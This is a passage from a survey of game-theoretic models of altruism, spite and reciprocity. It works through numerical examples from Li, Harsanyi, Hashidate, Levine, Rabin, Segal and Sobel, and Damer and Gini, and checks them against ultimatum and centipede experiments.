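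Trencsenyi studies the same game but describes attitudes as rankings of the four outcomes. He used a computer program to search for private games in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and found four. In each, the player and the supposed opponent are each either an altruist, who most wants to be the lone cooperator, or a "cooperative" player. A cooperative player likes mutual cooperation best, then exploiting the other player, then mutual defection, and being exploited least.

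No fixed weight produces this cooperative ranking, because preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player takes a weight above 2/3, while preferring mutual defection to being exploited takes one below 1/4. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion can produce it. With a = 1 for being behind and b = 0.6 for being ahead, a player values mutual cooperation at 3, exploiting the other player at 2, mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at −5. Two cooperative players who recognize each other are in a Stag Hunt. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium there, since each player would do worse by cooperating alone, so even the strict definition doesn't ensure that they will cooperate.

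### What a single guess leaves out

Li's players are certain about each other's weights, even when they are wrong. A player who is unsure of another's weight can't simply use the average. Suppose a selfish proposer is dividing a dollar and thinks the responder's weight is equally likely to be 0 or −1/2. A responder with a weight of 0 accepts any positive amount, while one with a weight of −1/2 demands more than a third of the dollar. If the proposer offers one cent, the responder accepts half the time, and the proposer earns about 50 cents on average. If he offers 34 cents, the responder always accepts, and he keeps 66. But if he treats the average weight of −1/4 as certain, he will offer 21 cents. The spiteful responder refuses this, so the proposer earns about 40 cents on average, less than either of the other offers would earn him.

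The model also cannot represent beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Ann has a weight of 1/2 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game and correctly believes that Bob has the same. If she thinks he considers her selfish, she will expect him to anticipate her defection and cooperate, so she will defect. If she thinks he considers her very altruistic, she will expect him to defect, so she will cooperate. Her own weight and the weight she attributes to Bob are the same in both cases. Solving for an equilibrium of her private game hides this difficulty, because she has to assume that Bob is analysing the same table, including her real weight. Sasaki and Kijima state the assumption for hypergames in general: each player believes that everyone knows her version of the game to be the true one, that everyone knows this, and so on.

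*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) sorts such models by level. In a first-level hypergame, the players have different views of the game but don't realize it. Li's model is of this kind. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the others may see the game differently. A third-level hypergame adds one player's beliefs about what a second player believes about a third player's view. The survey stops at the third level because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further.

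### Harsanyi's Bayesian games

If Ann's choice depends on what Bob believes about her, it also depends on what he believes about her beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with players who don't know each other's payoffs. His solution, now called a Bayesian game, replaces the sequence of beliefs with one lottery.

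Before the game starts, the lottery gives each player a type. A type includes everything the player knows privately, such as her payoffs and her information about the others. Each player learns her own type but not the other players' types. Everyone knows the probabilities in the lottery, which economists call the common prior. A strategy specifies what a player would do as each of her possible types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given the other players' strategies and the probabilities it assigns to their types.

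A player's type can be the weight she puts on the other player's payoff. Suppose people are either kind or selfish, and the lottery picks two kind people 40 percent of the time, two selfish people 40 percent of the time, and one of each 20 percent of the time. If Ann is kind, she can work out that Bob is kind with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. If she is selfish, the probability is 20 percent. Bob can do the same calculation for each type of Ann, so he knows what she would believe in either case, and she knows that he knows. The players can work out beliefs of any order from the same lottery, so nobody has to list them.

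Harsanyi's method can reproduce Li's outcome without anyone holding a false belief about the population. Suppose 10 percent of people have a weight of 1/3 and 90 percent have a weight of 1/5, and the lottery picks the two players independently. Those with a weight of 1/5 always defect. Those with a weight of 1/3 know that they will probably meet a defector, so they cooperate. In one game out of a hundred, two people with a weight of 1/3 meet and both cooperate, although each had correctly judged that the other would probably defect.

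This pattern lasts only while such people are rare. A player with a weight of 1/3 wants to cooperate if the other player's chance of cooperating is below 1/4, wants to defect if it is above 1/4, and is indifferent at 1/4. In a symmetric equilibrium, where players of the same type use the same strategy, people with a weight of 1/3 have to randomize once they make up more than a quarter of the population. Each cooperates half the time if they are half the population, and a quarter of the time if they are all of it. The overall rate of cooperation is 25 percent in both cases, although the second population is more altruistic.

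Sasaki and Kijima show that any hypergame of the kind they study can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. Rewritten this way, Li's example has two types of each player. The real Ann has a weight of 1/3 and is certain that she faces a Bob with a weight of 1/5, while the real Bob has a weight of 1/3 and is certain that he faces an Ann with a weight of 1/5. No single lottery over types could give them both these beliefs, because each is certain of an opponent who never appears. Harsanyi mostly assumed that players' beliefs come from one such lottery, called a common prior, but he also extended his theory to beliefs that do not.

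If every type maximizes its payoff under its own beliefs, the real Ann and Bob cooperate and their imagined opponents defect. Sasaki and Kijima prove that hyper Nash equilibria correspond to Bayesian equilibria of this sort. At least one such Bayesian equilibrium exists if players can randomize and there are finitely many players, types and strategies. The version of Li's theorem that holds is that all the players can act sensibly given their beliefs, though their actions need not be best responses to one another.

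Levine had already modeled attitudes with a Bayesian game in 1998. Each player draws an altruism coefficient independently from a distribution that all players know, and sees only her own. Levine assumes the distribution is the same in every game, so that he can estimate it from one experiment and test it on another. When players move in turn, an early move can reveal something about a player's attitude. For example, a proposer who demands nearly all the money is more likely to be spiteful.

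### When trust reduces cooperation

In a two-player game, Ann doesn't need to know Bob's exact weight. What matters to her is the chance q that he will cooperate. The equation for the mixed equilibrium of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, solved for her weight w instead of q, shows that she cooperates if

w ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q)

The right-hand side rises with q, so the more likely she thinks Bob is to cooperate, the more she has to care about him to cooperate herself. With a weight of 1/3, she cooperates only if q is at most 1/4. If q is 1/10, cooperation is worth 1.9 to her and defection 1.7. If q is 1/2, cooperation is worth 2.83 and defection 3.17. Evidence that Bob is kinder than she thought can therefore make her defect.

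With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, which middling weights turn into a Stag Hunt, the condition becomes

w ≥ (2 − q)/(3 + q)

Now the required weight falls as q rises, and a player with a weight of 1/3 cooperates only if q is at least 3/4. The two games happen to be mirror images:

| Chance that the other player cooperates | Weight needed with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Weight needed with payoffs 5, 4, 2, 0 |
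|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3/4 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

In his September 2026 paper, Hashidate derives this rule for any prisoner's dilemma. Trust raises the required weight if "greed", T − R, is greater than "fear", P − S, and lowers it if fear is greater. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is what she loses by cooperating with a defector.

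The effect of trust also depends on the form of the player's attitude. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the inequity-averse player with an a of 1 and a b of 0.6 would never cooperate with someone she is sure will defect, because she would fall behind. She cooperates only if q is at least 6/7, so trust makes her more cooperative, while it makes a player with a fixed weight less cooperative in the same game. This follows from a condition for inequity-averse players in Hashidate's appendix.

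### One equilibrium or several

In equilibrium, q equals the share of people who cooperate when they expect q. Hashidate proves that if greed is at least as great as fear, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, where both players use the same minimum weight for cooperating. As q rises, fewer people are willing to cooperate, so the share of cooperators can equal q at only one point. If fear is greater, more people cooperate as q rises, so the share can equal q at several points.

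Suppose people's weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if everyone expects a share q of people to cooperate, the share who do is 4(1 − q)/(4 − q). The two shares are equal at about 0.54, so in equilibrium 54 percent of people cooperate, those with weights above 0.44. People may have trouble finding this equilibrium by trial and error. If everyone expects 50 percent to cooperate, 57 percent do, and if everyone then expects 57 percent, only 50 percent do. Hashidate finds a similar cycle, between 50 and 64 percent, in his own example.

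With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the same population has two equilibria. If people expect a share q to cooperate, the share willing to cooperate is 4q/(3 + q), which equals q only at 0 and 1. If people expect nobody to cooperate, nobody does, and if they expect everybody to, everybody does. Hashidate gives an example with the same pattern and treats it as his main result, because neither the payoffs nor the population determines which equilibrium occurs.

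Universal defection is fragile in this example, though. If everyone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other player will cooperate, 13 percent cooperate. If they expect 13 percent, 16 percent do, and the share keeps rising until everybody cooperates. Both equilibria are more robust if the weights are more alike. When all weights lie between 0.4 and 0.5, nobody cooperates if they all think the chance of cooperation is below 1/3, and everybody does if they all think it is above 4/7. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is only one equilibrium, with 62 percent cooperation, because some people always cooperate and others never do.

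Cooperation can be a coordination problem even without private information. Two players who both have a weight of 0.45, and know it, are in a Stag Hunt with two equilibria that don't involve randomizing. Hashidate says that private information creates the coordination problem. He overlooks the case of known weights partly because his proposition for it lists only one equilibrium for each pair of players. With a wide enough spread of weights, private information can even remove the multiplicity.

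Hashidate also concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. This can happen. Suppose two players have weights of 0.3, and each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other's weight is above 2/3. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, both cooperate, although each is much less altruistic than the other thinks. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same players, with the same beliefs, both defect. But Hashidate's population includes only people with weights between the two thresholds, whose choices depend on their beliefs by definition. For everyone else, the weight alone determines the choice.

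In this model, players don't need a common prior, so Ann and Bob may disagree about how altruistic people are. But to find an equilibrium, Ann still has to know how likely Bob thinks she is to cooperate, because his decision depends on it. This regress of beliefs about beliefs stops only if each of them knows the other's beliefs.

### Doubting one's own beliefs

Finally, Hashidate lets players distrust their own estimates. A player starts with a best guess about how weights are distributed, then shifts probability towards less altruistic opponents. A parameter θ measures her confidence, and the lower it is, the larger the shift. In his example, T is 10, R is 5, P is 1 and S is 0, and the best guess is that all weights between 1/9 and 1 are equally likely. If both players' weights were known, a player in his model would cooperate half the time against an opponent whose weight was 3/7. Under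 the best guess, the chance that the opponent's weight is above 3/7 is 64 percent. It falls to 57 percent when θ is 20, 36 percent when θ is 5 and 1 percent when θ is 1.

Hashidate counts cooperation as viable when this chance is at least half, which in this example requires a θ of about 10.3 or more. He proves that there is always one such threshold. However, the proof works only if the best guess gives a chance of at least half, and the proposition omits this condition. He concludes that doubt can destroy cooperation even when the best guess is right.

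This result relies on what he describes as an approximation, and it conflicts with his exact rule. Greed is greater than fear in this example, so a player who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate. If she lowers q, her estimate of the chance that her opponent cooperates, from 57 to 10 percent, the altruism weight she needs falls from 0.49 to 0.16. Doubt about the opponent should therefore make her more willing to cooperate. His conclusion fits games where fear is greater than greed. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, lowering q from 90 to 50 percent raises the weight she needs from 0.28 to 0.43.

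The same correction applies to an experiment that Hashidate proposes. He predicts that of two people who are equally altruistic and hold the same belief about a partner's generosity, the one more confident in that belief will cooperate more. By his exact rule, this should be true when fear is greater than greed but not when greed is greater, so testing it would require games of both kinds. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini used four games, none of which has fear greater than greed.

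## Altruism, exploitation and reciprocity as responses to another's attitude

Li also uses supposed weights to compare how much a player cares about someone with how much she thinks that person cares about her. In Li's terms, Ann is exploiting Bob if her weight on him is below the weight she supposes he puts on her, altruistic if it is above, and playing tit-for-tat if the two are equal. Altruism in the usual sense only requires a positive weight.

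### Testing Li's definitions

The table applies these definitions to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, supposing that Ann and Bob know each other's weights:

| Ann's weight on Bob | Bob's weight on Ann | Li's term for Ann | Outcome | Points for Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | exploiting | only Bob cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | exploiting | both cooperate | 3, 3 |
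| 0.1 | 0.2 | exploiting | both defect | 1, 1 |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | altruistic | both defect | 1, 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | altruistic | one cooperates, or both randomize | 5, 0 or 0, 5, or a mixture |

Only the top row looks like exploitation, because Bob cooperates whatever Ann does and she takes advantage of it. If Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.9, she gives up 2 points so that Bob gets 3, yet Li would still call her exploiting. If Ann's weight is −0.1 and Bob's is −0.5, she would pay 10 cents to make Bob lose a dollar, yet she counts as altruistic because he would pay 50 cents to do the same to her. In the last row, Ann may even defect and get 5 points while Bob gets none.

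The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. Most philosophers agree that the exploiter must also benefit. Giving medical interns long hours and low pay can be exploitation because hospitals or patients may gain from it, but insulting medical students is abuse instead because nobody gains. Li's definition requires neither a benefit nor unfairness. A small child who knows that her parents would give up more for her than she would for them is exploiting them in Li's sense, though she does nothing unfair.

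The definition also misses some familiar cases of exploitation. Suppose someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off with the water than without it, but the seller has taken unfair advantage of her. If neither cares about the other, both weights are 0, and Li would say that they are playing tit-for-tat. He may only mean "exploit" in the sense in which a chess player exploits a weak defence, which implies no wrongdoing. But the chess player gains something by it, and Ann gains nothing from having a weight of 0.8 when Bob's is 0.9.

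The definitions do capture a difference in generosity. Suppose Ann and Bob each have many chances to do the other a favour worth $1, at a cost that is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1. If Ann gives Bob's payoff a weight of 0.3, she does the favours that cost her less than 30 cents. If Bob gives hers a weight of 0.8, he does those that cost him less than 80. For every chance they each get, Ann receives 80 cents on average and spends 4.5, while Bob receives 30 and spends 32, so he would be slightly better off if neither did any favours. If the weights are instead 0.8 for Ann and 0.9 for Bob, both benefit, with average net gains of 58 cents for Ann and 39.5 for Bob.

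Even this comparison depends on the units. Multiplying Bob's payoffs by 10 changes Ann's weight on his payoffs from 0.6 to 0.06 and Bob's weight on hers from 0.5 to 5, so Ann changes from altruistic to exploiting in Li's sense.

Tit-for-tat usually means a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Li's tit-for-tat player instead changes her own weight to match the other's. This rule doesn't determine how much the players will care about each other, since their weights match whether both are 1 or both are −2. If both players update at once, their weights may never match. For example, if Ann starts at 0.2, Bob starts at 0.8, and each adopts the other's last weight, they swap weights in every round.

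### Responding to character

Levine avoids this problem by separating a player's weight from her general disposition. Each player i has a fixed coefficient a_i between −1 and 1, which is negative for a spiteful person and positive for an altruistic one. Her weight on player j is

w_ij = (a_i + λ × a_j)/(1 + λ)

where λ is a number from 0 to 1, the same for everyone. If λ is 0, the other player's character makes no difference. If λ is 1, both coefficients count equally, so the two players put the same weight on each other, as Li's tit-for-tat players do. Ann's weight depends on Bob's coefficient and not on his weight on her, so neither has to wait for the other to settle.

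Suppose λ is 1/2, Ann's coefficient is 0.3 and Bob's is 0.8. Her weight on him is then about 0.47, and his on her is about 0.63. The weights add up to 1.1, as the coefficients do, but they are closer together. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a player needs a weight of at least 2/3 to cooperate regardless of what the other does. Bob's coefficient of 0.8 would have been enough, but his weight of 0.63 is not.

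Bob can behave very differently towards different people. If he meets someone with a coefficient of −0.9, the weight he puts on that person's payoff falls to 0.23 and he always defects. A player with a coefficient of 0, whom Levine calls selfish, also responds to others, and puts a weight of 0.27 on Bob's payoff.

Players don't know each other's coefficients, so they must infer them from each other's actions. Suppose a mildly altruistic responder in the ultimatum game has a coefficient of 0.1. If she thinks the proposer's coefficient is 0, the weight she puts on his payoff is 0.07, and she accepts any positive offer. But if he offers her $1 out of $10, she may conclude that his coefficient is −0.8. The weight then falls to −0.2, and she refuses the $1, as she would any offer below about $1.67.

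Levine points out that altruistic proposers also have a reason to ask for less, because a responder who accepts a large demand is probably altruistic, and an altruistic proposer would rather not take money from an altruistic person. Levine finds that a λ of 0 is inconsistent with the results of ultimatum experiments.

In his words, players care about whether their opponents are "nice people", not about whether they play fairly, so he doesn't have to define a fair outcome for every game. Conduct matters only as evidence of a player's coefficient. If Ann already knows Bob's coefficient, her weight on him stays the same however he treats her.

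### Staying slightly ahead

Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, use a simpler rule for computer programs that play a series of randomly generated games. Each program estimates its opponent's current attitude, the weight the opponent puts on the program's payoff, and sets its own attitude 0.1 higher, limiting the result to the range 0 to 1.

Each program is meant only to raise its own score, so Damer and Gini limit the attitudes it can take. A negative attitude would make a program give up points to lower the other's score in retaliation. Two programs with attitudes above 1 could waste points because each would try to give the other the larger share.

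If two such programs start with attitudes of 0 and estimate each other accurately, both move to 0.1, then 0.2, and so on up to 1. If each instead set its attitude 0.1 below its estimate, both would stay at 0. In tests where two of the programs played each other, adding 0 or any larger amount to the estimate produced cooperation and higher payoffs. Damer and Gini chose to add 0.1 because it was enough for full cooperation and limited the possible loss. Against a selfish opponent, a program that has learned the opponent's attitude keeps its own at 0.1. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so for any given action by the opponent, this can lower the program's payoff by at most 0.1 per game.

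To estimate attitudes, a program starts with 400 guesses about its opponent. Each guess covers the opponent's attitude, what the opponent believes about the program's attitude, and which Nash equilibrium the opponent will choose if there are several. After each game, the program gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted the opponent's action. When a few guesses have nearly all the weight, it draws a new set close to those few.

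Playing a variety of games makes it easier for the programs to infer an opponent's attitude. If they played only the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they couldn't distinguish an attitude of 0 from one of 0.2, because players with either attitude always defect. Other games have different thresholds for cooperation, so some can reveal the difference. The programs could still make useful predictions when an opponent's attitude drifted gradually, but they couldn't learn fast enough when the chance of the opponent switching to an entirely new one was above 5 percent per game.

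### Games in which beliefs matter directly

Levine's players use beliefs to work out what the others are like and what they will do. In a psychological game, beliefs also enter the players' preferences directly. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed the theory of such games in 1989. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, illustrate it with a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she gives the driver a smaller tip than he expects. If she has $10, gives a tip of t, and the driver expects τ, her utility is

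(10 − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

where θ measures how strongly she feels guilt. If θ is 2 and the driver expects $3, a tip of $3 is worth 7 to her, a tip of $2 is worth 6, and a tip of $4 is also worth 6. She gives $3. If he expected $5, she would give $5, although the amounts of money she could choose between would be the same. As in the dictator game, a fixed weight can't make either tip her single best choice.

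Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, uses psychological games to model people who help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. He measures Ann's kindness by comparing what she gives Bob with what she could have given him. Taking as fixed the strategy she expects from him, her kindness is

k_A = (Bob's payoff − his equitable payoff)/(his highest payoff − his lowest payoff)

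Bob's equitable payoff is the average of his highest payoff and his lowest efficient one. A payoff is efficient if no other choice by Ann would have made one of them better off without hurting the other. If Ann can't affect Bob's payoff, her kindness is 0.

Without the restriction to efficient payoffs, Ann could look kind just for not choosing a terrible option. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example, a proposer can offer 5, offer 1, or explode a bomb that gives both players −100. The average of 5 and −100 is −47.5, so even the offer of 1 would look generous.

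Ann's utility also depends on how kind she thinks Bob is being to her, k_B:

U_A = m_A + k_B × (1 + k_A)

If k_B is positive, she gains by being kind in return, and if it is negative, she gains by being unkind. To judge Bob's kindness, she needs beliefs about what he will do and what he expects her to do, because his options depend on her choice. In a fairness equilibrium, each player maximizes this utility and all these beliefs are correct.

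### Two equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, Baumann and Baumann (2025) work through the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all multiplied by a positive number X that represents the stakes.

Suppose Ann and Bob both expect mutual cooperation. If Bob cooperates, Ann can give him 3X or nothing, so his equitable payoff is 1.5X. Her kindness is 0.5 if she cooperates and −0.5 if she defects. Bob's kindness to her is 0.5, because he is cooperating in the same situation. Her utility is therefore

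- 3X + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3X + 0.75 from cooperating
- 5X + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5X + 0.25 from defecting

She cooperates if X is at most 1/4. Now suppose both expect mutual defection. If Bob defects, Ann can give him 5X by cooperating or X by defecting. Her kindness is again 0.5 if she cooperates and −0.5 if she defects, but Bob's is now −0.5. Her payoff is X − 0.25 from defecting and −0.75 from cooperating, so she defects whatever the stakes. Mutual defection is therefore always a fairness equilibrium, while mutual cooperation is one only when the stakes are low.

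These utilities imply a weight that Ann puts on Bob's payoff. At mutual cooperation, an extra unit for Bob raises Ann's kindness by 1/(3X), and each unit of kindness is worth 0.5 to her, so the weight is 0.5/(3X). When X is 1/4, this equals 2/3, exactly the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. At mutual defection with the same stakes, the weight is −0.5/(4X), or −1/2. The same two people can therefore put positive or negative weights on each other's payoffs in the same game, depending on what they expect of each other.

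Outcomes in which only one player cooperates are never fairness equilibria, because the cooperator would resent the defector and defect too, although they are equilibria with fixed weights between 1/4 and 2/3.

Rabin argues that a fixed degree of altruism can't make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria in his prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. This is true because a player must put a weight of at least 1/2 on the other's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator, but only 1/5 to cooperate with a defector. Other prisoner's dilemmas can have both equilibria. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, for example, fixed weights of 1/2 turn the game into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

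### Why changing the payoffs is not enough

Rabin gives a stronger example, in which no change to the payoffs could produce his result. Ann and Bob each go to the opera or to a boxing match. If both go to the opera, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 1/2. If both go to the boxing match, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get 0.

Suppose Ann expects Bob to go to the boxing match. If she thinks he expects to meet her there, his choice is good for both of them and his kindness is 0. She goes to the match and gets 1/2. But if she thinks he expects her to go to the opera, he is giving up 1/2 to leave her with nothing, and his kindness is −1. Going to the match is then worth 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 to her. Going to the opera gives her no material payoff, but it also leaves Bob with nothing, which makes her kindness −1 and her utility 0, so she goes to the opera.

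Both outcomes are fairness equilibria. Bob makes the same choice in each, but Ann strictly prefers the match in one and the opera in the other. A payoff table contains only one ranking of Ann's choices for each choice Bob makes, so it can't represent both preferences.

Rabin also distinguishes a favour from something a person had to do. If Bob has no choice but to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, he can't affect Ann's payoff, so his kindness is 0. She feels no gratitude and defects.

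In Rabin's model, concern for others matters less as the stakes rise. Rabin thinks most people would refuse 10 cents out of $1 but accept $1 million out of $10 million. With a fixed weight on the other player's payoff, the two offers would be equivalent. Baumann and Baumann question how Rabin applies this idea to roadside stalls where farmers leave vegetables beside a locked cash box fixed to the table. In his model, every customer would steal the money if there were enough of it and they could get at it. The farmers may instead believe that most people are honest and that a few would steal whatever they could. Levine's model can represent such differences because his players have different coefficients of altruism.

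### When players move in turn

Rabin's model applies to two players who move at the same time. In 2004, Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended it to games where players take turns. In their version, players reassess each other's kindness after each move. Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate the approach with a game in which Ann can leave Bob with $5 or let him decide. If he decides, he can take $9 and leave her $1, or give her $9 and keep $1.

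If Ann expects Bob to take the $9, letting him decide is generous, because she expects him to get $9 instead of $5. If she expects him to give her the $9, letting him decide is greedy, because she is trying to leave him with $1. So if Bob cares enough about reciprocity, he wants to do the opposite of what she expects. Bob therefore can't have a definite plan that Ann correctly predicts, even though he moves last and knows what each choice will bring.

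In this theory, a player's kindness is the amount she gives, in dollars, minus the average of the most and least she could give. Bob's utility is his own money plus θ times the product of his kindness and Ann's. Suppose θ is 1 and Ann thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Bob will take the $9. Her kindness is then 1. Taking the $9 is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to Bob, and giving it to her is worth 1 + 4 = 5. Since the two choices are equally good for him, he is willing to take the money three-quarters of the time, as she expects.

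### Responding to conduct without psychological games

In *Tit for Tat*, Segal and Sobel (1999) show that Ann's weight can depend on Bob's behaviour without depending on what he believes. They start with her preferences over her own strategies, given his strategy. They assume that these preferences are continuous and that mixing two strategies with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change how she ranks them. They also assume that if two of her strategies give Bob the same expected payoff, she prefers the one that gives her more, and is indifferent if her own payoff is also the same.

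Segal and Sobel derive the weighted sum from these assumptions and a theorem by Harsanyi. Ann maximizes her own material payoff plus a weight times Bob's, but the weight can differ between his strategies. A further axiom makes the weight rise when Bob is nicer. Suppose Ann is indifferent between $4 for herself and nothing for Bob, and $3 for herself and $2 for him. Then her weight is 1/2. If Bob switches to a strategy that she considers nicer and she has the same two options, the axiom requires her to choose the second, so her weight is now above 1/2.

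Segal and Sobel suggest two measures of niceness, the best payoff that Bob's strategy makes possible for Ann and the worst payoff it could leave her with. They illustrate the theory with a dinner for which Ann brings the main course and Bob brings the wine:

| | Bob brings red | Bob brings white |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann brings beef** | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| **Ann brings pheasant** | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

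If Ann were selfish, she would always bring pheasant. She prefers red wine, so if Bob brings it, she may put a weight above 1/2 on his payoff. She then brings beef, which gives her 5 less than pheasant would and gives him 10 more. If he brings white, the weight she puts on his payoff may fall below −1/10. She then brings beef to punish him, which lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 10. If he tosses a coin to choose the wine, she may put a weight of 0 on his payoff, and she then brings pheasant.

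Beef is therefore her only best response to red and also to white, but not to an even chance of each. This is impossible in standard game theory, where a strategy that is better against both wines is also better against any mixture of them.

In Segal and Sobel's theory, however, each of Bob's strategies gives Ann only one weight in a given game, so going to the match can't be friendly in one equilibrium and hostile in another, as it can in Rabin's. Segal and Sobel also place few restrictions on the size of the weights, and they acknowledge that, without further assumptions, their theory can't explain why equal splits are so common in ultimatum experiments.

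### Character, conduct or intention

If Ann sees Bob cheat Carol, Levine's formula lowers the weight Ann puts on Bob's payoff, because cheating is a sign of bad character whoever the victim is. Rabin's model has only two players, so it can't represent how Bob treats Carol. Segal and Sobel's formula can include more players, but they don't specify how Ann should judge someone who is nice to one person and mean to another.

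An ultimatum experiment that Falk and colleagues published in 2003 helps to compare these theories. Proposers could offer a split that gave them 8 and the responder 2, and the experimenters varied the alternative offer. Shi (2025) reports in *Essays on Conditional Cooperation* that 44.4 percent of responders refused this split when the alternative was an even one, and 26.7 percent refused it when the alternative was 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder. When the proposer had no real choice, 18 percent refused.

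Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure of kindness predicts the wrong order for the first two refusal rates. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, his kindness is 2 − (5 + 2)/2 = −1.5 when he could have offered 5, and 2 − (8 + 2)/2 = −3 when he could have offered 8. The measure therefore predicts more refusals in the second case. Shi's explanation is that a proposer has a good excuse for not accepting 2 himself. Shi's own measure accounts for what the proposer would have had to give up.

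Levine's theory can explain the order. Suppose a proposer knows these refusal rates and expects responders to accept the alternative, and leave aside what their acceptance would reveal about them. If the alternative is an even split, he asks for 8 only if his weight on the responder is below about −0.14. If the alternative leaves him with 2, he asks for 8 whenever his weight is below about 0.59. So asking for 8 is a clear sign of spite in the first case but not in the second.

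The 18 percent of responders who reject the offer are a problem for theories based only on intentions, because a proposer without a choice is neither kind nor unkind. Shi adds a separate concern for how much each player receives. In Levine's theory, these responders may simply be spiteful, since anyone who puts a weight below −1/4 on the proposer's payoff would rather both got nothing than accept 2 while the proposer gets 8.

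## What experiments show about the weights people use

Levine's theory attributes refused offers partly to spite towards strangers. He estimated how common such spite is from ultimatum experiments, then checked whether the same population would behave as real players do in other games. His estimates fit several games well, but later experiments found much less spite than those estimates imply.

### Three types of player

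The data come from ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Levine used only the last of ten rounds, when the players had had time to learn the game. He scaled the sums to $10 and sorted 130 proposals by how much the proposer demanded for himself:

| Proposer's demand | Share of proposers | Share accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% | $5.00 |
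| About $6 | 52% | 82% | $4.92 |
| About $7 | 20% | 65% | $4.55 |

A proposer who cared only about money would have done best by demanding $5. Levine assumes that altruistic players demand $5, normal players $6 and spiteful players $7. Responders come from the same population, so 28 percent of them are altruistic, 52 percent normal and 20 percent spiteful.

If only spiteful responders refuse a demand for $6, 80 percent accept it, which is close to the actual 82 percent. A demand for $7 is harder to explain. Even if all the altruistic responders accept it, another 37 percent of the population, or about 71 percent of the normal players, must accept it to match the observed acceptance rate. Since some normal players accept and others refuse, Levine concludes that they are indifferent between accepting and refusing.

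Fixed weights can't explain this. A normal responder who accepts gets $3 and leaves the proposer $7, so she is indifferent only if 3 + 7w = 0, which makes her weight −3/7, or about −0.43. But suppose she puts the same weight on responders when she is the proposer. Her two possible demands are then worth

- 0.80 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = 3.43 if she demands $6
- 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = 3.71 if she demands $7

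A normal player should demand $7, yet normal players are defined as those who demand $6. Anyone spiteful enough to consider refusing $3 would also be too spiteful to offer $4. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, and none worked.

The contradiction disappears if a player's weight depends partly on the other player's character, as in Levine's formula. He sets the coefficient of spiteful players at −0.9, that of normal players at −0.22, and λ, the importance of the other player's character, at 0.45. A normal responder who faces a demand for $7 concludes that the proposer is spiteful, so her weight on his payoff is −0.43. When she is the proposer and demands $6, only normal and altruistic responders accept, and her weight on their payoffs averages about −0.16. Demanding $6 is now worth 4.27 to her, slightly more than the 4.25 she gets from demanding $7.

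Other numbers fit these data too. The altruistic players' coefficient could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, because they accept all three demands at any value in that range. Even with every number fixed, the model has other equilibria, in which all proposers demand $7 or all demand $8. The model with Levine's three types is therefore consistent with the data but doesn't predict them.

### A test on the centipede game

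In the centipede game, two players take turns to either take most of a sum of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the sum. Levine used a four-move version that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1992:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
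| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

A selfish Bob takes at move 4, so a selfish Ann takes at move 3, and so on back to the start, where Ann takes 40 cents. Only 8 percent of first players took at the start. At the last move, 18 percent of second players passed, giving up $1.60 so that the first player gained $5.60. Passing there requires a weight of at least 1.60/5.60, or about 0.29, on the first player's gain. By then both players have shown that they are altruistic, and Levine's formula makes the weight between two players of the same type equal to their coefficient. He therefore sets the altruistic coefficient at 0.29.

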